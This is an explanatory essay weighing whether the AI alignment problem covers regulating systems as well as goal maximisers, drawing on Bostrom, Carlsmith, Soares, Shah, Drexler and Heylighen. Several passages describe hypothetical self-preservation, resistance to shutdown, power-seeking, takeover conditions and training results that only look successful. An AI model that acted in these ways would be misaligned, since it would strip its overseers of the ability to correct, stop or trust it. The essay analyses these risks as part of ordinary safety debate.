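# Does the alignment problem apply to AI systems that regulate rather than optimise?

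## What the classic alignment problem says, and what regulating means

The AI alignment problem is how to get very capable AI systems to act in line with human purposes. Most writers on the problem start with a machine that pursues some objective as far as it can, and ask how to give it the right one. Critics reply that this describes only one kind of machine. A system might instead keep a few quantities within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. It might imitate human writing, or act on many conflicting dispositions. Whether the alignment problem applies to such systems depends partly on what "optimising" means, and the word has at least three senses.

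### The classic problem

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the science of control and communication), gave an early version of the alignment problem in 1960. He warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who quotes this warning in his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. In the *New York Times*, Russell (2019) called this model a mistake because we lose if the objective is wrong and the machine is more intelligent than we are.

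The problem comes from what the designers left out of the objective. According to a passage in Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a system that controls many variables but has an objective that depends on only some of them will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

For example, a system might run a farm with tonnes of grain as its only objective. Successive loads of fertiliser raise the harvest from 8 tonnes a hectare to 8.9, then 9, then 9.01, and each load does more harm to the river downstream. A human farmer would stop at some point because the river matters too. The system's objective gives the river no weight, so even the last hundredth of a tonne justifies any amount of damage to it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Dario Amodei and colleagues making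 the same point, that an agent with a narrow objective might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

The traditional illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The modern one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). It would have reason to turn every available material, including people, into paperclips.

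According to Turner, such a clever machine may well recognise that nobody wanted this. But that knowledge won't change what it does unless its objective gives weight to what people wanted.

Writing a better objective is not enough to solve the problem. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) criticised the habit of proposing a simple design that supposedly suffices. He thought the problem solvable, but only by a system that learns human values in detail and inherits them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a program that has to maximise human happiness measures it by counting smiling faces, so it fills the universe with molecule-sized smileys. The count of smiles is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In *Value is Fragile*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky claims that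 a future without this detailed inheritance "will contain almost nothing of worth".

The argument that a machine with a silly goal could be dangerous rests on two claims from Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no restriction on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its final goal. He adds that the thesis concerns what is possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and its own continued operation.

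### Utility functions and maximisers

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Machine-learning engineers use close relatives of it under other names, and Peter Eckersley counts reward functions, loss functions and preference orderings among them. Since an action seldom settles the outcome for certain, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

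EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility.

Suppose a system manages a paperclip factory, and its utility is the number of boxes produced. Plan A uses the wire in the storeroom and yields 100 boxes for certain. Plan B strips the wire from the town's telephone lines. It has a 50% chance of yielding 250 boxes and a 50% chance of yielding none, because someone may intervene. Plan A has an expected utility of 100, and Plan B has one of 0.5 × 250 + 0.5 × 0 = 125. The loss of the telephones doesn't affect these figures, because utility counts only boxes. A maximiser picks the available action with the highest expected utility, so it picks Plan B. It would drop Plan B for a Plan C worth 125.1, since a maximiser has no point at which the result is good enough. Bostrom (2014)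 reasons about AI in the same way in *Superintelligence*, where he argues that an AI with the goal of pleasing its sponsor will turn him into a grinning idiot if that is the action that best realises the goal.

A utility function doesn't have to give higher scores for more of something. Suppose the factory's target is exactly 100 boxes, and utility is minus the distance from 100. Plan A now scores 0. Plan B misses by 150 half the time and by 100 the other half, so its expected utility is −125, and the maximiser chooses Plan A. A system whose target can be missed by too much or too little is therefore still a maximiser if it chooses the plan with the highest expected utility.

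### Regulating a heated room

Russell's standard model covers much more than paperclip machines. One of his examples is the autopilot, which engineers design to minimise deviations from level flight. An autopilot is a textbook regulator, meaning a system that counteracts disturbances to keep chosen variables within a range. A disturbance is anything from outside the system, such as a gust of wind, that would push a variable out of that range.

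The vocabulary comes from physiology and cybernetics. The physiologist Walter Cannon used "homeostasis" for the body's way of keeping its internal conditions steady, and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby put the idea in formal terms. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, give the basic mechanism, negative feedback, as

u = K(r − y)

where y is the measured value, r the value it should have, K a constant for how strongly the regulator responds, and u the correction.

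A heated room shows what the formula does. Let the set point, r, be 20 °C, and let anything from 17 to 23 °C be acceptable. The room loses 0.1 kilowatts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, and the heater supplies 0.9 kilowatts for every degree the room is below 20 °C. When it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at 19 °C, where the heater supplies 0.9 kilowatts and the room loses the same amount. If the outside temperature then drops to 0 °C, the room cools slightly, the heater supplies more heat in response, and the room settles at 18 °C. This feedback limits the effect of a 10 °C drop outside to a 1 °C drop inside. If the heater had stayed at 0.9 kilowatts, the room would have cooled to 9 °C.

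Regulation also has limits. If the heater can supply at most 2 kilowatts, the room falls to 10 °C when it is −10 °C outside, well below the target range. In a heat wave the heater can't help, because it can't cool the room. Ashby generalised this in his law of requisite variety. As Wang and colleagues state it in a theorem, complete control requires a regulator with at least as many distinguishable states as the system it controls.

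Air temperature is seldom what matters in the end. If a frail person lives in the room, their body temperature has to stay within limits. Ashby called such a quantity an essential variable, which is one that must stay within limits for the regulated thing to survive or function. The heater never measures body temperature. It acts on the air, and the occupant stays well as long as air temperature is a fair guide to body temperature.

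Living things have many essential variables, and these interact. Heylighen reads Ashby as saying that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits, which doesn't require a single score to maximise. The limits can also change. In Wang and colleagues' version of ultrastability, Ashby's two-level arrangement, a slow outer loop revises the acceptable range when the fast inner loop repeatedly fails to keep the variables within it. In the house, the outer loop is the person who turns the dial, but in an autonomous system it could be part of the machine.

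### Three senses of "optimiser"

Russell's list of examples suggests that the heater is an optimiser, but many people would say it isn't. *Defining optimization*, an outline of research in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), says that no formal definition is generally accepted. People still tend to feel that they know an optimiser when they see one. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same word for three different ideas.

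In the *describable* sense, a system is an optimiser if some utility function fits its behaviour. The heater qualifies because we can write a function that gives the top score to what it does, which is to supply 0.9 kilowatts for each degree the room is below 20 °C. The more obvious function, closeness to 20 °C, does not fit. When it is 0 °C outside, a system maximising that function would run the heater at its full 2 kilowatts and hold the room at exactly 20 °C, whereas this heater supplies 1.8 kilowatts and leaves the room at 18 °C. We can write a function that fits any system, even a stone, which "maximises" lying still. We can therefore predict almost nothing about what a system will do next from the fact that it is an optimiser in this sense.

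In the *searching* sense, an optimiser internally represents several options, scores them and selects the best. A route planner does this when it compares thousands of routes and returns the shortest. The heater performs one subtraction and one multiplication. It doesn't list alternatives or forecast their results, so it is not an optimiser in this sense.

The *steering* sense applies to the whole physical process, meaning the device together with its surroundings. The process is an optimising system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. On a freezing day, the heated room ends up at 18 °C whether it starts at 5 °C or 25 °C, and it returns to 18 °C after a window has been open for ten minutes. The route planner is not part of an optimising system in this sense, at least as far as the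 journey goes, because nothing in it corrects for a wrong turn by the driver.

The heated room arguably passes the test, but the test is easy to pass. An unheated room also drifts to a small set of states, those at the outdoor temperature, and a metal bar with one hot end evens out in temperature by itself. A more useful measure is how many kinds of disturbance the process can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a low fence will stop it. A capable robot tasked with getting the ball down would lift it over the fence. The heater is much closer to the ball than to the robot on this measure, but it has a dial, which the ball lacks, and a small turn of it sends the process to a different target.

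An edge case in the definition matters for regulators. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser in the steering sense, because the water was already in the bottle and would not return if it got out. A very capable machine that guards a chess position and lets nobody touch the board would also have the same starting and target states, so a strict reading puts it in the same category as the bottle cap. That seems wrong, because the machine might harm someone who tried to move a piece.

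The classic alignment argument is about a system that searches well and can steer past almost any obstacle. The heater doesn't search and steers only weakly, so we can't infer anything about one from the other just because both are "optimisers".

### Kinds of system said not to optimise

Regulators are one alternative to optimisers. Another is the satisficer, which accepts any option above a threshold instead of seeking the best one. With a threshold of 90 expected boxes, a satisficing factory manager could choose Plan A, but it could also choose Plan B if that came up first, because the threshold doesn't protect the telephones.

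Large language models are harder to classify. Engineers first adjust a program, over vast amounts of text, until it predicts the next word well. This adjustment is plainly optimisation, and Russell includes algorithms that reduce prediction errors in his standard model. But the finished program doesn't necessarily search for anything. Heylighen argues that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from the user's prompt. Turner, however, describes how agents that learn from reward could acquire objectives in training that nobody chose, and plan towards them.

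The remaining candidate is a bundle of competing dispositions. Someone on a diet refuses cake at home and eats it at a party, and how much that person values cake may not explain both choices. Eckersley describes a related difficulty for machines that must pursue several objectives, none of which reduces to another.

People can easily talk past one another about these systems because there are three separate questions. The first is whether the argument for danger needs a maximiser. This is a question of logic, and one can settle it without knowing what anybody will build. The second is whether advanced AI systems will be maximisers. This is partly a forecast about what training produces and what developers choose to make. Someone could answer no and remain just as worried, having concluded that the danger never depended on maximisers. The third is what can go wrong with a system that is not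 a maximiser. Even the heater can go wrong. If its sensor reads five degrees too high, it will hold the frail occupant's room at a steady 13.5 °C on a freezing day.

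## The case that the problem applies to any sufficiently capable system

The heater in the cold room is harmless, but it can't order fuel, argue with the occupant or notice that someone plans to switch it off. People who think the alignment problem is general attribute its safety to this weakness, and they expect a system that could do all these things to be dangerous with almost any objective. Their traditional argument is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, that power is useful for achieving goals, and that harm follows when a goal leaves something out. Newer versions of the argument don't rely on utility functions.

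### Goals and intelligence

The case for the orthogonality thesis starts from the fact that a planner needs both a model that predicts what each action would lead to and a criterion for ranking the results. If a programmer changed the criterion, a route planner that finds the fastest way to Leeds could find the way with the most roundabouts instead, and doing so would take at least as much skill. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense covers the predicting and the searching but not the ranking, so making a machine better at planning doesn't give it better goals.

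A critic can accept this and reply that nobody will swap the ranking on purpose. For the argument to work, bad goals must be likely, not just possible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes two ways developers could produce such goals by accident. One is by training on a proxy objective. When developers used human feedback to teach a robot hand to grasp an object, the hand learned to move so that it only looked to the human as if it were grasping the object.

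A system can also learn the wrong goal even if its developers score exactly what they want. Suppose they train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for green arrows. If it does, it will go to the arrow even in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith also retells an experiment in which David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved simulated creatures in a world where trees gave shelter from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. Carlsmith says that how often such things will happen is an open empirical question.

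More intelligence won't necessarily correct a goal of this kind. Carlsmith imagines developers who train sophisticated agents to get bananas in a world full of people. The agents might come to understand "aligned behaviour" better than humans do, and behave well whenever doing so gets them bananas, while still caring only about bananas.

This step doesn't need a maximiser. A regulator can have the wrong set point just as a maximiser can have the wrong utility function.

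### Why most goals favour power

Carlsmith uses Bostrom's list of the means in the instrumental convergence thesis: self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom followed 2008 work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

For example, suppose a capable system has the goal of keeping a museum's paintings undamaged for a century. This goal is modest and doesn't involve maximising anything. But the system can't protect the paintings if someone switches it off in the third year or changes its goal to selling tickets. Better forecasting would help it predict floods, better technology would let it put out fires without soaking the canvases, and money would pay for a new roof. The system therefore has a reason to seek all these things, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.

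A simple case has already turned up in training. OpenAI had two teams of AI players play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much these players planned. OpenAI also did nothing to discourage them from taking objects.

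One objection is that plenty of intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this is because gaining power usually takes too much effort. Most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. For a system with far greater abilities than ours, gaining many kinds of power might be as easy as crossing the street. I think this reply is good but incomplete, because Carlsmith adds that people also hold back for ethical reasons, and perhaps developers can train AI systems to have similar limits.

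Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, with possible exceptions. One example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A in certain storms when its designers wanted power in town B too. It might plan cleverly towards this bad result without ever considering a plan that involves gaining power. Training might produce such a system, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. But the system would have to skip over useful options that it could find using its own model of the world, and Carlsmith suspects that this is delicate to arrange.

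The argument assumes a system that plans and prefers some results to others, but not one that always picks the best plan. The conclusion is stronger for a maximiser. If the museum system already has a 99.9% chance of success, a maximiser still has reason to take over the local fire brigade to gain another hundredth of a percentage point, provided that nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. A satisficer with a threshold of 99% has no such reason, though its threshold doesn't rule out the plan.

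### What happens to a value that the goal leaves out

Yudkowsky claims that value is fragile, which means a powerful system could be dangerous even if its goal were nearly correct. Humans have many values, and leaving out one of them could remove most of the value of the others. His best-known example is boredom. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of doing the same thing over and over might find the single best experience and fill the future with repetitions of it.

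This step does seem to need a maximiser, or something close to one, because the harm comes from pursuing the highest-ranked outcome when the ranking leaves out something that matters. A mind that accepted any sufficiently good experience could end up with some variety by luck.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe how the same harm can arise when developers push hard in training. Let M be the score that training raises, and G how well a system does what its developers want. The gap between them is

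ξ = M − G

As training selects systems with higher and higher M, the effect on G depends on whether extreme values are more common in G or in the gap between M and G.

Suppose a developer uses a simulator to test 1,000 programs for running a power grid. Most get a score close to their true quality, but one that would run the real grid badly exploits a bug that adds a huge number of points. The developer will get the bad program by taking the highest scorer, but has a 99% chance of getting a good one by picking at random from the 100 highest scorers.

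Maier and colleagues call this "strong Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They think it is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, but the mathematics they draw on covers only particular families of probability distributions. They also point out that nobody can write G down, so nobody can check how common its extreme values are. That is a reason for caution, but it does not rule out the harmless case.

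The developer does the selecting here. The winning program could be a plain regulator that never compares two options while it runs the grid.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

If an incomplete objective is dangerous, one can ask how much a designer would have to put into a safe one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical answer for one kind of agent. The designer's true preferences, r\*, give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent has only a proxy, r̂. It learns how the world responds to each policy π, which is a complete rule for what to do, and then chooses

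π̂ = argmax Σ ρ\*(o | π) × r̂(o)

where ρ\*(o | π) is the probability of outcome o under policy π, and argmax means the policy for which the sum is largest. In other words, the agent is a maximiser with r̂ as its utility function. The objective is "consequentialist" because it scores outcomes. Training a system to imitate human actions, by contrast, scores the actions themselves and falls outside the theorem.

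They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function rearranges the world into something unrecognisable. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected value to the designer falls below a threshold, V†, somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

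To keep a sufficiently capable agent above the threshold, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true preferences:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

The left side is the information in bits. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the best chance. The quantity q is the average value that results from maximising an unrelated reward function, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are:

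D(V† ‖ q) = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))

D grows roughly with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list, since most will turn out to be unattainable and the agent will need fallbacks.

If V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs take up. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if p is far smaller or safe outcomes are far rarer. Marklund and colleagues think real cases are like this. They give the example of a coding agent, where an outcome is a whole future history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one history might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of terabytes. But D depends on how hard it is to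 pick out *some* safe history. It reaches terabytes only if finding one by chance is as unlikely as guessing trillions of coin tosses in a row. Someone who thinks safe histories are fairly common can accept the theorem and reject the alarming conclusion.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. Real preferences are related, so anyone who learns that a town's residents hated one blackout can guess how they will feel about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. They argue that generalising within groups may help very little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave more realistic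 forms of generalisation to future work.

Another of their theorems concerns weaker agents. Suppose that the agent no longer simply maximises the proxy but chooses a mixture of policies, P, that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is a mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing. The second term is a penalty for straying from that harmless behaviour, and λ sets how hard the agent pushes. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive λ with which the agent does better than P₀, so long as some of the harmless policies may turn out better than others. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop the training early. The theorem doesn't tell them which λ to use, how large the gain will be, or whether the proxy they already have is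 a suitable one.

These results cover some regulating objectives. "Keep the grid's frequency as close as possible to 50 hertz" scores outcomes, so the first theorem applies to a maximiser with that objective if the other assumptions hold. It doesn't apply to the heater, because the heater never searches for the best policy. A language model that developers train with rewards and then deploy with its parameters frozen is a less clear case. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective once it is in use. It might behave as if it were, and they leave open the question of what conditions would make it safe.

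### Long tasks and obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) makes an argument that would apply to many systems besides maximisers. If it holds, developers can't avoid the problem just by not building maximisers. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the two have since made their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

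Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. A chess program "wants" checkmate in this sense because it gets there however you move. We might start to say that a blender "wants" to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This sense of "wanting" is close to the steering sense of "optimiser" and involves no utility function.

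Suppose a system has the job of building a railway over ten years. A supplier goes bankrupt, a tunnel floods, and a council refuses permission for a bridge. To succeed, the system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to the same target. Soares thinks the link between finishing such tasks and wanting things is almost a tautology. If the government decides in the sixth year to cancel the project and switch the system off, Soares argues that a system very good at getting past obstacles would treat that decision as another obstacle.

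Soares adds that the system's target need not be the one its developers intended. Early humans behaved as if they were trying to spread their genes, but the invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing other things. He admits that he gives even less argument for this claim.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees in a comment on Soares's post that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but he thinks Soares overstates the connection. One of Soares's examples of a long task is writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Christiano points out that an author can decide what will happen, make a note of it, and refer to it while writing the earlier chapters. If many long tasks break down into ordinary steps like these, success at them may require less stubbornness than Soares supposes.

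A critical review posted under Soares's essay accepts the connection but argues that it doesn't settle much. A system might want both to finish the railway and to act with integrity, and integrity could win when the two conflict. It might have been built to persist, but not to the point of betraying people. Or we could keep people in the loop instead of building systems that finish long tasks on their own.

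So a lot depends on whether skill at getting past floods and bankruptcies carries over to getting past overseers. Carlsmith reaches the same point in a version of the instrumental convergence argument that avoids words like "agent" and "goal". His first premise is that a system promotes a certain kind of outcome in many complex circumstances. His second is that we should expect this behaviour to carry over to a new circumstance, in which gaining power would promote that outcome. He concludes that we should expect the system to gain power there. As he says, the argument depends mostly on the second premise. That premise is weaker if the developers selected for systems that got results without any visible grab for power.

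Under Soares's definition, a system that kept a hospital at 20 °C through fuel shortages, burst pipes and a strike would want 20 °C just as the railway system wants a railway. The definition does not require a system to get as much as possible of anything. His argument depends on persistence and competence, and a regulator can have both.

### Planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith's main argument requires a system to do more than persist, but it doesn't require anything close to a maximiser. It concerns systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means that those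 models are good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as we can what would happen if someone tried to turn it off.

Carlsmith's argument drops much of the classic picture. The system needn't maximise expected utility, contain an explicit objective function, plan all the time or be able to modify itself. Its objectives can be complicated, short-term or different in different circumstances, and it can consist of parts that don't plan. Carlsmith imagines an automated chief executive in which one program proposes plans, another predicts the earnings from each, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical. The combined system pursues the goal of running the company, although no single program does.

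Carlsmith also doesn't require a safe machine to share all our values. He thinks that would be an odd requirement for a cleaning robot, which can do its job without information about its owner's views on politics or romance. A machine could be safe if it shut itself down, or asked someone what to do, whenever it met a situation its designers hadn't planned for. His argument can therefore hold even if Yudkowsky is wrong about the fragility of value. It requires systems whose flawed objectives give them reason to seek power in some of the situations they actually meet.

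These conditions still exclude many systems. Carlsmith says that thermostats don't plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does plan, but it models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it does so to promote some objective of its own.

Weaker conditions cover more systems, but they also make behaviour harder to predict. We can work out which option a maximiser will take if we know its utility function and beliefs, but if we know only that a system sometimes plans, we can infer only that it has some tendency to take power when power would help. Carlsmith says this is one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead, since people may slide between a loose and a strict notion of planning without noticing. Short-term objectives would weaken the tendency further, because most ways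 of gaining power take time to pay off. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith sorts the requirements for a deliberate takeover into three groups, which concern the system's ability to plan, the content of its goals, and whether a takeover is a sensible choice given its other options. The choice is sensible only if the attempt has a realistic chance of success, so a planner with a flawed goal may behave well for as long as people can easily stop it.

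On Carlsmith's account, regulating does not in itself exempt a system. The heater fails his conditions because it doesn't plan. But a system that kept a national grid stable could meet all of them if it forecast demand, anticipated what its operators would do, chose its plans accordingly, and was better than any human at something that brings real power in the world.

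## The case that the framing presupposes goal-maximising agents

Carlsmith's conditions describe a system that plans towards objectives. Critics of the classic argument think writers on AI risk took such a system for granted, and usually assumed it would also be a maximiser. Some of these critics say intelligence doesn't have to take this form, and others say it can't take this form in the real world.

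### An assumption that nobody stated

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah writes that when he entered the field, he thought the problem was to give an AI the right utility function, so he worked on inferring people's values from their behaviour. He later traced this view to a "pervasive assumption" in what he had read, that any superintelligent agent must be maximising some utility function over the long-term future. Writers often drew conclusions that depended on this assumption without stating it, which made it hard to notice and therefore to question.

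For example, the argument that a superintelligent AI would stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve its goal while off, assumes that the AI has a goal for the period after the switch-off. A system that translates each document it receives, and has no goal concerning later documents, would not have this reason to resist.

Shah adds that the assumption is easy to accept because theorists have long modelled rational agents as maximisers of expected utility, but he denies that their theorems show an intelligent system must have goals. He points out that programmers can write algorithms that choose actions without searching through the options and scoring the consequences. He argues that nobody knows enough to rule out building a safe superintelligence this way, though he doesn't claim to know how to do it. He concedes that superintelligent systems would quite likely be goal-directed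 by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient.

One of Shah's suggestions is an assistant that follows spoken requests with common sense. If its owner changes her mind halfway through a task, it doesn't resist, because it understands that she wouldn't want it to. We could describe this assistant as maximising the function "follow orders without doing anything people would reliably judge to be crazy". Shah dislikes such descriptions because they lead people to ask what happens if the function is slightly wrong. The assistant may contain no such function, in which case it is an optimiser only in the sense that its behaviour can be described as maximising one.

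The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist also asks why an intelligent system should have an outer layer with one fixed final goal. The paperclip machine's abilities are extremely flexible. It can learn chemistry, drop a theory that fails and notice when a method has stopped working, but it can never use these abilities to revise its final goal. People don't seem to have this outer layer. Someone who takes up the violin to please a parent may end up playing for love of it, or may give it up. The usual answer is that a system will protect its final goal, since changing it would lead to less of what the system now wants. But that only explains what a system with a fixed final goal would do, not why it would have one.

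### Superintelligent services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described what advanced AI might look like without a goal-maximising agent. He objected that studies of the subject usually treat AI as a mind inside a "rational utility-directed agent". Scholars had developed that abstraction as an idealised model of human decision-makers, and Drexler thought actual AI systems were quite unlike minds.

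Drexler starts instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks they perform for people. In the slides for his January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he argues that research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so engineers can automate it bit by bit. If they automate enough of it, they will be able to produce a new service for almost any task on request. Drexler regards this ability as general intelligence, even though no single system has it.

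Suppose a hospital asks a development service for a program that reads a new kind of scan. The service gathers examples, then trains, tests and delivers the program. Each part of the service can be better than any human at its job, and none needs a goal that outlasts the job. Agents can still exist, but only as one product among others, or in Drexler's phrase, quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, "a class of service-providing products". Scott Alexander's review of Drexler's report, *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate that handles puns in hundreds of languages but wouldn't want to take over the world, or even to become better at translating.

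Drexler called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so it is partly advice about what to build. Richard Ngo discussed it with him over several months and wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he thought the ideas were important but doubted many of the conclusions.

Shah's own sketch of how services might handle a long project raises a difficulty. A planning service spends an hour producing a plan, then a second service spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever runs after it. Neither plans beyond its hour, though Shah notes that each could still be goal-directed within it. But if the instructions are always directed towards the same railway, the chain as a whole may steer towards that railway for ten years. It would then resemble Carlsmith's automated chief executive, which pursues a goal that none of its component programs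 has. Drexler's picture shows how people could have very capable AI without a unified agent, but someone could still assemble such an agent out of services.

### Many values and no total score

Heylighen goes further than Drexler and argues that no real-world intelligence could work as a single-minded maximiser.

He starts from Ashby's point about keeping many connected variables within limits. Because the variables affect one another, nobody can assess them separately and add up the results. Even a shopper with 24 criteria for a purchase couldn't say how many points a product should get for elegance, whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, or whether the scores should be added at all.

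Animals manage without calculating an overall score for their situation. When an animal bites into a bitter berry, the taste makes it spit the berry out. Without this reaction, natural selection would still act against eating poisonous berries, but more slowly, by killing the animals that ate them. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. Evolution later added selectors that act further in advance. For example, an animal that can picture the pain of thorns avoids the thorn bush instead of pulling back once it is hurt. Each selector responds to its own part of the situation, much as a thermostat, a smoke alarm and a damp sensor each respond to one condition in a house, and none of them calculates how good the house is overall.

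Selectors often conflict. Heylighen observes that we eat without restraint when we are hungry and remember our diet when we are less hungry. An animal creeping towards food may hear a twig crack, and its fear then overrides its hunger. He thinks this inconsistency is useful because other selectors will counteract an extreme plan that looks excellent by one standard. If people resemble these animals, that would explain why even a dedicated paperclip manufacturer eventually stops work to eat.

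This protection covers only what some selector responds to. As Heylighen says, an animal may eat a sweet fruit that is poisonous, and evolution corrects only the mistakes that animals make systematically. A farmer with dozens of competing concerns will still poison the river if none of them involves the river. A system with many values is less likely to leave out something important, but it still can.

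### The frame problem

Heylighen's main argument concerns the amount of calculation that a maximiser would need. A player who wanted to find the best possible chess move by brute force would have to consider every way the game could go. There are about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, which gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take any of 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Outside games and texts, the number of things that could happen next has no limit. Heylighen uses the term "frame problem" for the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant.

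Animals avoid the problem because their values direct their attention before they deliberate. A rabbit notices the hawk and ignores the pebbles. Heylighen argues that language models avoid it in a similar way, because they have learned from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible. People's knowledge and values both affect what they write, so the model learns the two together. If a user types "Killing innocent people is", the model is likely to continue with "morally wrong", and practically certain not to continue with "a type of motor sport".

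The first of Heylighen's two conclusions is that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He argues that their values help them find relevant answers, so removing the values would also remove much of the intelligence. If a user asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he says, the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material is zero. The model chooses each step because it is plausible in context, not just because it could in principle lead to more paperclips.

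Heylighen also concludes that instrumental convergence fails. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to prepare for an endless list of problems, such as termites, floods, sunspots and software bugs. The remedies would also interfere with one another. Replacing wooden beams with metal ones to stop termites would introduce rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would introduce concrete rot. No amount of computing power would let the AI complete the list, so Heylighen considers the takeover scenarios astronomically unlikely. He makes an exception for machines that evolve to maintain and copy themselves, which he thinks could become dangerous.

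### Rules of thumb

No player can examine all of those 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, so no player can be an exact maximiser. Yet computers have beaten the best human players for decades while examining a minute fraction of them. A typical chess program looks some moves ahead, gives each resulting position a rough score and drops the lines that look bad. All its rules of thumb serve the single goal of winning, and it has no competing values to moderate its play.

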